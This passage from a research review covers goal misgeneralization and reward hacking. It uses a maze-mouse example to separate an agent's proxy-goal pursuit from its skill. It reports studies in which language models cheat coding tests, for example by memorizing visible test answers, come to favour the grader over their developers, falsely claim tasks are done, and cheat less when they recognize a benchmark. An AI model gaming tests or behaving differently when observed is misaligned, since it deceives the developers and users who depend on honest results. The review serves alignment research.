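The full method's accuracy falls to 79.0% when the calculation excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Still, the method predicts two-stage agents fairly well after learning only from single-stage ones. The earlier stage clearly matters, since ignoring it makes the predictions much worse, but the order of the stages adds little on average. This average may understate the effect of order where goals overlap, because the two goals had no feature in common for half of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis. Brown and Young also think their method may not fully capture the effects of order.

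### What a curriculum adds

Brown and Young's two-stage training is only partly comparable to a curriculum, because its stages rewarded different objects, whereas a curriculum usually keeps the same reward throughout. An agent that moved from blue diamonds to red crosses without distractors never saw a blue diamond in its second stage. Its old preference survived, but nothing in the new training discouraged it. In contrast, a mouse in a distinguishing maze can go to the empty corner and earn nothing, so its training can discourage a preference for the corner.

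Distractors are a closer match, and the equations of latent policy gradients show how they could correct a goal. Suppose an agent that used to pursue red diamonds now trains on red crosses, with a red diamond in the maze as a distractor. It reaches the diamond in 60% of episodes, the cross in 35% and neither in 5%. In the simplified version with equally salient features, the update changes the three values in these proportions:

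- cross: 1 − 0.35 = +0.65
- diamond: −0.60
- red: 0.65 − 0.60 = +0.05

Training now lowers the value of the old goal, and red no longer blocks learning about the cross, because red doesn't help to distinguish the two objects. But the whole update shrinks when the agent rarely reaches the cross. If it reached the cross in only 1% of episodes, the push towards crosses would be about eight times weaker. An agent that strongly favours its old goal would therefore be slow to start changing, even in mazes suited to replacing that goal.

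The study also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one run for each training history. Its stages were short, and Brown and Young note that much longer training might weaken the influence of early values. In the cheese mazes, though, very long runs of domain randomization corrected the goal less than most curricula did in far fewer steps.

In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) kept the task the same and changed only the training data. They trained an image classifier for 2,500 passes through a dataset. For the first 1,000 passes, the dataset had either too few images or many wrong labels, and after that it was normal. The classifier's accuracy on the training images recovered almost completely, but its accuracy on new images stayed lower than that of a classifier trained on normal data throughout.

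In a follow-up experiment, early features that were nearly useless for the final task did little harm. The most harmful features were relevant but not quite right, apparently because the network reused them instead of learning better ones. A good proxy goal is also relevant but not quite right. As a remedy, Igl and colleagues periodically trained a fresh network to copy the agent's behaviour, which improved performance in new levels of several games. But this might not remove a proxy goal, because a fresh network that copied a mouse only in mazes with cheese in the corner could learn to seek either the cheese or the corner.

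Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found in *Complexity Matters* that classifiers did not forget misleading features even after fully learning the correct ones. If agents behave similarly, a mouse that reliably goes for cheese might still be somewhat drawn to the corner.

### Language models trained in stages

Companies also train language models in stages, so researchers can test whether early alignment training lasts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this with a model about the size of o4-mini. Midtraining comes between a model's general training on text and its later training for particular abilities. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing aligned actions, another trained on the same number about misaligned actions, and a third skipped this stage. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics, code and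 other questions, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the copy trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. But these two copies scored about the same on most of the more realistic conversation tests, and on one of those tests the copy trained on misaligned documents behaved better. When the models were tested as agents, the average scores of all three copies did not differ significantly.

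These results conflict with the smaller study that OpenAI was trying to scale up. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model that had seen extra documents about aligned AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time after later training, compared with 34% for a model that hadn't. Later reasoning training may have replaced the early tendencies in OpenAI's models, or the documents may never have taught a goal broad enough to affect realistic tasks. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Reading about good behaviour is also quite different from earning a reward for it.

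In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) provide a closer parallel to training in which distinguishing levels are rare. Their models choose crews for trading ships, either by following a charter of fair rules or by maximizing profit. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens, or pieces of text, that favoured the charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

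Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. The effect was smaller in the reverse experiment, in which a model first trained to favour profit went from choosing profit 92% of the time to 46%. A few distinguishing examples can therefore overcome a lot of earlier training. However, these examples showed the model the right choice directly, while a mouse has to find the cheese for itself.

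Early training also had less influence under reinforcement learning, even when the rewards did not distinguish the two motives. In an experiment with a different model, midtraining on the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points after training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. An early goal can thus lose influence without any training that specifically counts against it.

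The models' statements about their motives poorly predicted their behaviour. In ordinary conversation, the model trained on the 164 conflicting examples endorsed the charter about as often as the model trained without them, but it rarely followed the charter when doing so cost money.

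## Whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more

The CoinRun and cheese-maze agents were trained on a correct reward but still learnt the wrong goal. In other cases the reward is wrong. If a programmer mistakenly rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that runs there has learnt what it was trained to do. *Reward hacking* is when an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers call the faulty reward the proxy reward, and the designers' real measure of success the true reward.

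Training in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner can correct a mouse that has learnt the wrong lesson from a correct reward. But if the program still rewards the mouse for reaching the corner in those mazes, the same training makes the mouse worse, so a faulty reward needs a different remedy.

Experiments with faulty rewards still show what extra skill does once an agent is pursuing a proxy. Execution success k rises while the reward keeps the proxy-pursuit rate q high, much as the planning mouse's predictions improve while its idea of reward stays wrong. These experiments are weak evidence about whether q would fall under a correct reward.

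### Nine faulty rewards in four simulations

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. Its agents drove cars in simulated traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient and flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine faulty rewards for these tasks. Four gave the right considerations the wrong weights, four measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in only part of the road network.

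They then trained networks of different sizes on each faulty reward. Depending on the simulation, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. For five of the nine faulty rewards, they also earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden and came with a change in behaviour.

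One sudden drop happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys, but the faulty reward increased with average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks kept their car stopped on the ramp.

An invented example shows how a car can raise the average speed by not merging. Suppose ten cars each have to travel 3 kilometres, and one of them starts on the ramp. If it merges, all ten drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 120 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 30 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds, so the average speed of the ten cars rises to 27 metres per second. But if it is still there when the simulation ends after ten minutes, the average journey time is at least 150 seconds.

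One of the researchers sorted agents trained on this reward into acceptable and problematic ones. Of the 23 that were clearly one or the other, 7 were problematic. The acceptable agent used as the standard had a single hidden layer of only four units. Programs that tried to detect problematic agents by comparing each agent's actions with the standard's scored between 53% and 71%, where guessing scores 50%.

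In the calculation with q and k, an agent gets better at reaching its proxy gradually. These agents instead found a new and more harmful way to earn the proxy reward, which was hard to predict from the smaller agents' results.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways:

- **Training time.** A faulty Riverraid reward put too little weight on flying smoothly. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but with longer training the true reward fell.
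- **Precision of actions.** In traffic, the researchers rounded the agent's accelerations more or less coarsely. Finer control lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.
- **Quality of observations.** In the epidemic, testing more people gave the agent better information. The true reward fell slightly, again with a similar proxy reward.

The last two results are weaker evidence for the worry, since the agents did not become noticeably better at earning the proxy reward.

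Extra skill also did no harm in some cases. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised the score too. The harm was debatable in the diabetes simulation, where larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. The true reward counted only the cost, but a patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network.

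In most cases, Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between proxy and true rewards, even where agents went on to exploit the difference. Only the highway reward based on average speed had a negative correlation.

### Language models under a fixed reward

More recently, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so training against cheating cannot explain differences between the copies.

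The researchers wanted to know whether the model follows its developers or the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The two usually agree, so the researchers invented documents in which they conflict. They trained one version of each copy on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second version on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both versions a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

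The early copy broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, although the trend varied between evaluations.

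This is a change in what the model aims at, which corresponds to q. In Pan's experiments the target was fixed from the start, but here training seems to have moved the model towards a proxy. The evidence comes from only one training run, and the late copy had both more skill and more practice with graders, so the rise may not have come from skill.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold similar to Pan's sudden drops. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to have a measurable ability to predict what the evaluator would accept.

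But *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied model size while keeping the reward design fixed, and found that larger models hacked less. No combination of model size, reward and data eliminated hacking. The lowest rate was 11.9%, for a model with 32 billion parameters and the better reward.

These trends may differ because skill improves honest work as well as cheating. Suppose that honest success and a successful cheat both earn a reward of 1. Switching to a cheat that works 60% of the time would double the expected reward of a model that solves 30% of its tasks honestly, but would lower that of a model that solves 95%. On the highway, by contrast, parking the car earned more than even the best possible merge, so extra skill only helped the agent find the exploit.

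In *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tested this with coding agents on 30 programming projects, from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Every agent could pass nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, but it never reached zero.

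Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking. Some of it clearly was, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. But a model may also fail the hidden tests because it cannot design a large program. The larger gaps of weaker models could therefore reflect low skill rather than a stronger tendency to pursue the proxy.

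The search experiments avoid part of this problem because they give the same model more attempts at the same visible tests. The gap persisted with more attempts, and the most severe cases often got worse.

### Rates across successive models

Anthropic gives its models coding tasks that have no honest solution and counts how often they cheat the tests. *Reward Hacking*, a web page on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, and the technology site All Things How report these rates:

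| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt discouraging hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The hacking rate under an ordinary prompt did not change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, but it fell by two thirds under a prompt that discouraged hacking. The newer model seems to have become better at following an explicit instruction, but no better at inferring without one that people don't want it to cheat.

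Later models also show both gains and losses. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but it behaves slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it checked cheated on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With 475 runs each, the differences between these three models are small enough to be chance. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were 9.1% and 7.8%. The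 institute thought cheating depended largely on how companies train their models, including alignment training, and not only on capability.

The strongest models now rarely cheat on some tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

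On a different benchmark, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large gap between the same two Claude models. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2's lower rate may come partly from recognizing tests. On one task, adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, but they are a reason not to treat a lower cheating rate as proof of a better goal.

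Task difficulty also complicates comparisons over time. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking in more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but no significant trend across models by date. It could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks. As models improve, they need to cheat less often on a fixed benchmark, even if they would cheat as much as before on tasks at the limit of their abilities.

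The comparisons between released models don't isolate the effect of capability, because companies improve their models' skills and train them against cheating at the same time. The o3 run had no such safety training, and the grader's influence on the model grew. But the larger multimodal models cheated less under the same reward, so the evidence doesn't establish that skill makes models cheat more and safety training hides the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help separate these causes.

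### When a curriculum finds a mistake in the reward

The guarantee for regret-based training assumes that the reward is right on every level. If it is wrong on a few rare levels, a failure-targeted curriculum may select those levels for training, because an agent that behaves as intended scores badly there.

Suppose the maze program has a bug in one maze in a thousand. In these mazes, the cheese is away from the corner, but the program rewards the mouse for reaching the corner. A mouse that fetches the cheese earns nothing, although it could have earned a return close to 1. Its measured regret is therefore close to 1, and the curriculum replays the maze.

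Say that replay raises the share of mis-scored mazes to one in five. In a run of 6,100 batches of 256 mazes, the mouse would meet about 312,000 mis-scored mazes instead of about 1,600. The table shows an invented mix of 1,000 training mazes and the average reward for two simple strategies, ignoring delays:

| | Random sampling | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 989 | 780 |
| Cheese elsewhere, correctly scored | 10 | 20 |
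| Cheese elsewhere, mis-scored | 1 | 200 |
| Average reward for always going to the cheese | 0.999 | 0.800 |
| Average reward for always going to the corner | 0.990 | 0.980 |

Going to the cheese earns slightly more than going to the corner under random sampling but much less under the curriculum, so training under the curriculum favours the proxy goal. The correctly scored mazes could counteract this, but they are scarce because the mouse has already mastered them and has almost no regret there.

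If the mouse then switches to the corner, those mazes regain their high regret and the curriculum brings them back. To see where this would settle, suppose the mouse cannot tell correctly scored mazes from mis-scored ones and goes to the corner with probability x whenever the cheese is elsewhere. Its regret is about x in the correctly scored mazes and 1 − x in the mis-scored ones. Perfect regret-based training would minimize the larger of the two, which leaves the mouse with a q of 0.5, however rare the bug is. Training for the highest average reward on random mazes would give a q of zero, since correctly scored mazes outnumber mis-scored ones by ten to one when the cheese is elsewhere.

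Domain randomization is forgiving of rare mistakes in the reward for the same reason that it can leave a proxy goal in place.

The outcome is milder if the mouse can recognize the faulty mazes. For example, if the bug occurs only when the cheese is next to the bottom wall, the mouse can learn to go to the corner in those mazes and to the cheese in all others. The damage is then limited to about one maze in a thousand, unless the habit spreads. There is some evidence that such habits spread in language models. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learnt to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards whatever it believed the grader preferred, compared with 33 points for the original model.

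Real curricula only estimate regret, so they may miss a mis-scored maze if the mouse has never been to its corner. But a mouse that used to go to the corner may have earned a return close to 1 in a stored maze of this kind before it learnt to prefer cheese. As the mouse's average return there falls, the maze's estimated regret rises. A curriculum that has just corrected a proxy goal could then start to reinforce it again. Bugs that withhold all reward are less of a problem, because the true regret is then zero.

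For language models, the equivalent is a programming task with a broken test that rejects correct solutions, so cheating may be the only way to pass. Choosing tasks by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, would not filter these tasks out. If a model cheated successfully on 45% of its attempts at an impossible task, the task's learnability would be about 0.248, close to the maximum of 0.25.

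Agents may cheat more on difficult tasks even when the tests are sound. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), the rate of hacking rose steadily with difficulty for most of the five models and in most environments. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found lower rates on the harder of two sets of coding problems, apparently because the cheats were harder to carry out too. Neither experiment used a failure-targeted curriculum, but together they suggest that the risk is greatest on tasks that are hard to do honestly but easy to cheat on.

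A curriculum does make mistakes in the reward easier to find. In the maze example, designers would have to inspect about a thousand random mazes to find one that was mis-scored, but only about five chosen by the curriculum. They could then fix the reward and continue training.

This kind of inspection would not expose a model whose goal is to do whatever the grader rewards. Such a model earns high reward on both correctly scored and mis-scored tasks, so it has little regret on either, and a curriculum that targets high regret would not prioritize them. For a similar reason, Højmark and colleagues warn that training on a wider range of tasks may not remove this goal.

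## How to measure competence and goal separately

An agent's success rate or cheating rate depends on both what it aims at and how well it pursues that aim. To tell whether a curriculum corrected a proxy goal or only made the agent more skilful, researchers need separate estimates of q, how often the agent heads for the proxy, and k, how reliably it gets where it is heading. Estimating q and k from the agent's behaviour requires some assumption about how goals lead to behaviour.

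### One path, three explanations

Suppose a mouse starts at the bottom-left of a maze, walks straight up to the empty top-left corner and stays there. The cheese is two squares to the right of the corner, with a wall in between. At least three explanations fit this path:

- The mouse wants to reach the corner and plans well.
- The mouse wants the cheese but plans badly. It moves to the spot that looks closest to the cheese and gets stuck behind the wall.
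- The mouse has no goal, only a habit of moving up when it can and left when it can't.

Testing in more mazes narrows this down. If the cheese moves to the bottom-right, only the poor planner should change course. If a new wall blocks the direct route to the corner, the good planner should go around it, while the mouse with the habit should get stuck.

But no number of mazes can show what the mouse wants if we know nothing about how it plans, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They model behaviour as a policy π that a planner p produces from a reward function R, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce π. A mouse that always goes to the corner could therefore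 want cheese, or even hate corners, and have a planner that sends it to the corner anyway.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't separate the mouse's competence from its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Some of the shortest descriptions are absurd, such as a mouse that wants nothing and behaves this way regardless, or one that plans perfectly and gets a reward for whatever it does. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a mouse that always does its best to reach the corner behaves the same as one that hates the corner and always picks its own worst option.

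Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible accounts of human motives are complicated because people have so many biases. A sensible account of a mouse in a grid may be as short as the absurd ones, in which case we couldn't choose between them by simplicity and would need a further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "normative assumption", a belief about what counts as roughly rational behaviour that we can't get from observation alone. Estimates of q and k rely on such an assumption. If a mouse reliably finds cheese in one maze, we assume it could do so in an equally hard one, and look for another explanation when it doesn't.

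The commenter on *2-D Robustness* who defended Mikulik's two scales gave examples of outside information that can distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. People can often tell whether someone failed through incompetence or never meant to succeed. Engineers know what reward they gave a robot that searches for a plan, so when it does badly in a new place, they can often see that the search was too hard for it. Further training or a different prompt can also help show which of the two caused a failure.

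Researchers could briefly reward the mouse for reaching cheese in unfamiliar mazes. If it soon takes efficient routes, it probably could already navigate and had been going to the corner for another reason. If it improves as slowly as an untrained mouse, it probably lacked the skill. The comparison with an untrained mouse is essential because the retraining might itself teach some navigation.

Behaviour in familiar situations is an especially weak guide to behaviour in new ones, even when we know the agent's goal and it acts optimally. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work for its usual patients, and must choose between them for people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit everything observed so far. Under one model, the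 first treatment would help 20% of the new patients and the second would help 80%, so the AI would choose the second. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%, so it would choose the first.

Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out choices an agent might make under a new condition, especially when that condition was already common in the data. Because this isn't always possible, a mouse's record in mazes with the cheese in the corner can't replace testing it in mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

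### Two targets to estimate the goal

The most direct way to estimate q is to put two targets in a maze, make them equally easy to reach, and count how often the agent goes to each. If k is the same for both targets, the counts give both quantities:

- q = arrivals at the proxy ÷ all arrivals
- k = all arrivals ÷ all runs

Suppose a mouse reaches the corner in 45 of 100 runs, the cheese in 30 and neither in 25. The estimates are 0.6 for q (45 of 75 arrivals) and 0.75 for k (75 of 100 runs). But if k is actually 0.9 for the corner and 0.6 for the cheese, the mouse must have headed for each of them 50 times, so q is 0.5. Even if k is the same for both, chance could easily shift an estimate of q based on 75 arrivals by 0.1.

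Episodes in which the agent never reaches an object are hard to interpret. In the two-object mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, an episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had reached neither object. The agent may have got lost, or it may not have been pursuing either object.

One remedy is to record where the agent turns as well as where it ends up. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) with a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5-by-5 region. They looked at the *decision square*, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. A mouse that turns towards the cheese there but later gets lost still counts as heading for the cheese, although a single turn can also be a mistake.

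The mouse's choice depended on the maze. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps to reach it, so two targets at the same walking distance may not make a fair choice. The same mouse can also have a low q in one set of mazes and a high q in another, so estimates from before and after training are comparable only if they use the same kind of maze.

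An agent's mistakes can reveal that it is drawn to something other than its goal, even if it nearly always succeeds. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in a grid that also contained a useless key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

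### One target to estimate the skill

Removing one of the targets gives a cleaner estimate of k. In Cheese on a Dish, researchers could take away the dish and count how often the mouse reaches the cheese, then take away the cheese and count how often it reaches the dish. When the target is a corner, it is harder to remove, but researchers can seal it off with walls.

Removing one target works only if the mouse pursues the one that remains. A mouse that pursues only dishes may ignore the cheese when there is no dish, and its k for cheese will look close to zero however well it navigates. Removing a familiar object also creates a new situation, which may itself disrupt the mouse's behavior.

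Once k for the proxy is known, dividing the average proxy return by it gives a rough estimate of q. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in k. If the average proxy return is 0.40 and k is between 0.45 and 0.55, q could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used a similar approach to ask whether language models fully apply their abilities to a task. Their measure is:

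goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score its abilities allow − random score)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The researchers first tested how accurately the model measured a block when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured that accurately and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Most models fell short of their simulated scores in some tasks, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task.

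In the maze, the measure is closely related to q. If a mouse moving at random never reaches the cheese, the agent's actual score is (1 − q)k and the best score its abilities allow is k, so its goal-directedness towards the cheese is 1 − q.

However, the measure does not show what the agent pursued instead. Everitt and colleagues note that a model might take few measurements because it was trained to keep its answers short. They also have to assume that a model tries harder on the simple test than on the full task. If it holds back on both, they underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

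### Retraining a second agent

Another reader of Mikulik's essay proposed a measure of skill that relies less on people's judgement of what counts as competent:

1. Infer the reward function that the agent seems to pursue in new situations.
2. Train a new agent on this reward until it does as well as the first.
3. Count the training steps this takes.

If a new mouse needs 20 million training steps to match one corner-seeking mouse and 120 million to match another, the second is probably the better navigator. This method could measure an agent's skill even when its goal isn't the one its designers intended.

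The first step brings back the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Methods that infer rewards from behaviour usually assume that the agent plans well, perhaps with some random errors. If a mouse wants cheese but keeps getting stuck in the same dead end, such a method may infer that the dead end is the mouse's goal. The new agent then learns to go there, and the step count measures how hard it is to reach the dead end.

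Comparisons between different goals are also unreliable, because a new agent may learn to reach a fixed corner sooner than it learns to find cheese. If a mouse switched from the corner to the cheese and also got better at navigating, both changes would raise the count. The proposal is most useful when two agents clearly pursue the same goal and researchers want to know which pursues it more skilfully.

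### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A more formal approach is to ask how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it has a particular goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their version *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a policy π and a goal that we can write as a utility function U:

MEG(π, U) = max over β of the expected sum, over the agent's decisions, of [log π_β(action) − log(1/n)]

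Here n is the number of available actions, and π_β is a model agent that pursues U with a level of skill set by β. For a single decision, it chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). When β is zero it acts at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. The formula finds the β that best predicts the real agent's actions and measures how much better this prediction is than a random guess.

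In their example, cheese lies to a mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives the model agent an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

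Scoring the same mouse for two goals can separate a mixed goal from a lack of skill. Suppose that the cheese is again on either side with equal probability, and that the corner is always on the left:

| Invented mouse | Goes to the cheese's side | MEG for cheese | MEG for the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the two goals at random each time, never makes a mistake | 75% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Always wants the cheese, goes the wrong way 25% of the time | 75% | 0.13 | 0 |
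| Always goes to the corner | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

The first two mice do equally well at getting cheese, but only the first has a positive score for the corner.

The result depends on the test mazes. If the cheese were always on the same side as the corner, the two goals would predict the same actions and get the same score. They would also get the same score if the cheese were always on the opposite side, because MEG treats consistently avoiding something as just as goal-directed as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance could fix the second problem.

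MEG also rises with skill. As MacDermott and colleagues made an agent in a small gridworld with a cliff act at random more often, its MEG for the true goal fell towards zero. MEG also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies achieve it. Calculating MEG requires running various policies in the environment, which may be impractical in complex settings.

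Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask whether a mouse that goes to the cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a maze with no cheese, no route is better than any other, so wandering at random can't be distinguished from looking for cheese. They conclude that these measures reflect only how well a formal model fits a system.

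This is a good reason not to treat q as the agent's one true goal. It matters less when designers compare two goals they specified in advance, because they can observe whether training made the mouse go to the cheese more often and the corner less often. But a mouse that stops going to the corner may have adopted a third goal that nobody thought to test.

### Looking inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for the mouse's goals in its network, which has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through the network, they found eleven channels (groups of activations) that track the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced these activations with ones from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

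Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value could also redirect the mouse. It often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, especially when that part was near its usual route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit to the activations, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted this difference from the activations as the mouse chose its moves. The mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding the difference a second time did not have this effect.

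These edits show that information about the cheese affects the mouse's choices, which observation alone cannot show. Finding that information in the network is not enough, because a network that steers the mouse only toward the corner could still encode where the cheese is. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, on another maze-solving mouse. At most of the network's main stages, the probes detected cheese at a particular square almost perfectly. Even a successful edit does not give a value for q, because researchers choose how strong to make the edit.

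Probes can also help explain failures of skill. Arghal and colleagues used them to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's internal map of each grid, then checked its moves against this map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the reconstructed maps were imprecise, and with only four possible moves, some mistakes would match a map by chance.

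It is also unclear how much the model relied on the information that the probes read. Changing the activations at a single layer did not affect its moves. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports a similar problem in earlier work on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers could read features of the maze with simple probes but struggled to control the network by editing those features, probably because each edit also disturbed an unrelated feature.

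In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers studied an agent with no built-in planner. They read its plans for where to step and where to push boxes, and changed those plans by editing its activations. If researchers could read a mouse's plans as clearly, they could record where it was heading even when it never arrived, and so estimate q much more directly.

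### Two agents with the same success rate

Here are two invented mice, tested in mazes with the cheese away from the corner. For simplicity, each has the same k for both goals:

| | Mouse A | Mouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-pursuit rate, q | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Execution success, k | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the cheese, (1 − q)k | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Reaches the corner, qk | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Reaches neither, 1 − k | 0.10 | 0.50 |
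| Reaches a target when it is the only one | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Share of arrivals that are at the corner | 50% | 10% |
| Would reach the cheese with perfect navigation | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Both mice reach the cheese in 45% of runs, so a test of intended reward alone would rate them about equal. If reaching the cheese is worth 1 and reaching the corner is worth −3, the average value of a run is −0.90 for mouse A and 0.30 for mouse B. Practice at navigation could double the rate at which mouse B reaches the cheese. It would raise mouse A's rate to at most 50%, and mouse A would still reach the corner as often as the cheese.

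## Experiments that could tell the two outcomes apart

When training improves an agent's success rate, it may have changed the agent's goal, its skill or both. Six experiments could show which. Most are proposals, but researchers have run parts of several.

The experiments test three expectations:

- **Skill-only view.** A failure-targeted curriculum raises execution success k but leaves the proxy-pursuit rate q about where it was.
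- **Correction view.** The curriculum lowers q, provided that some of the training levels are distinguishing.
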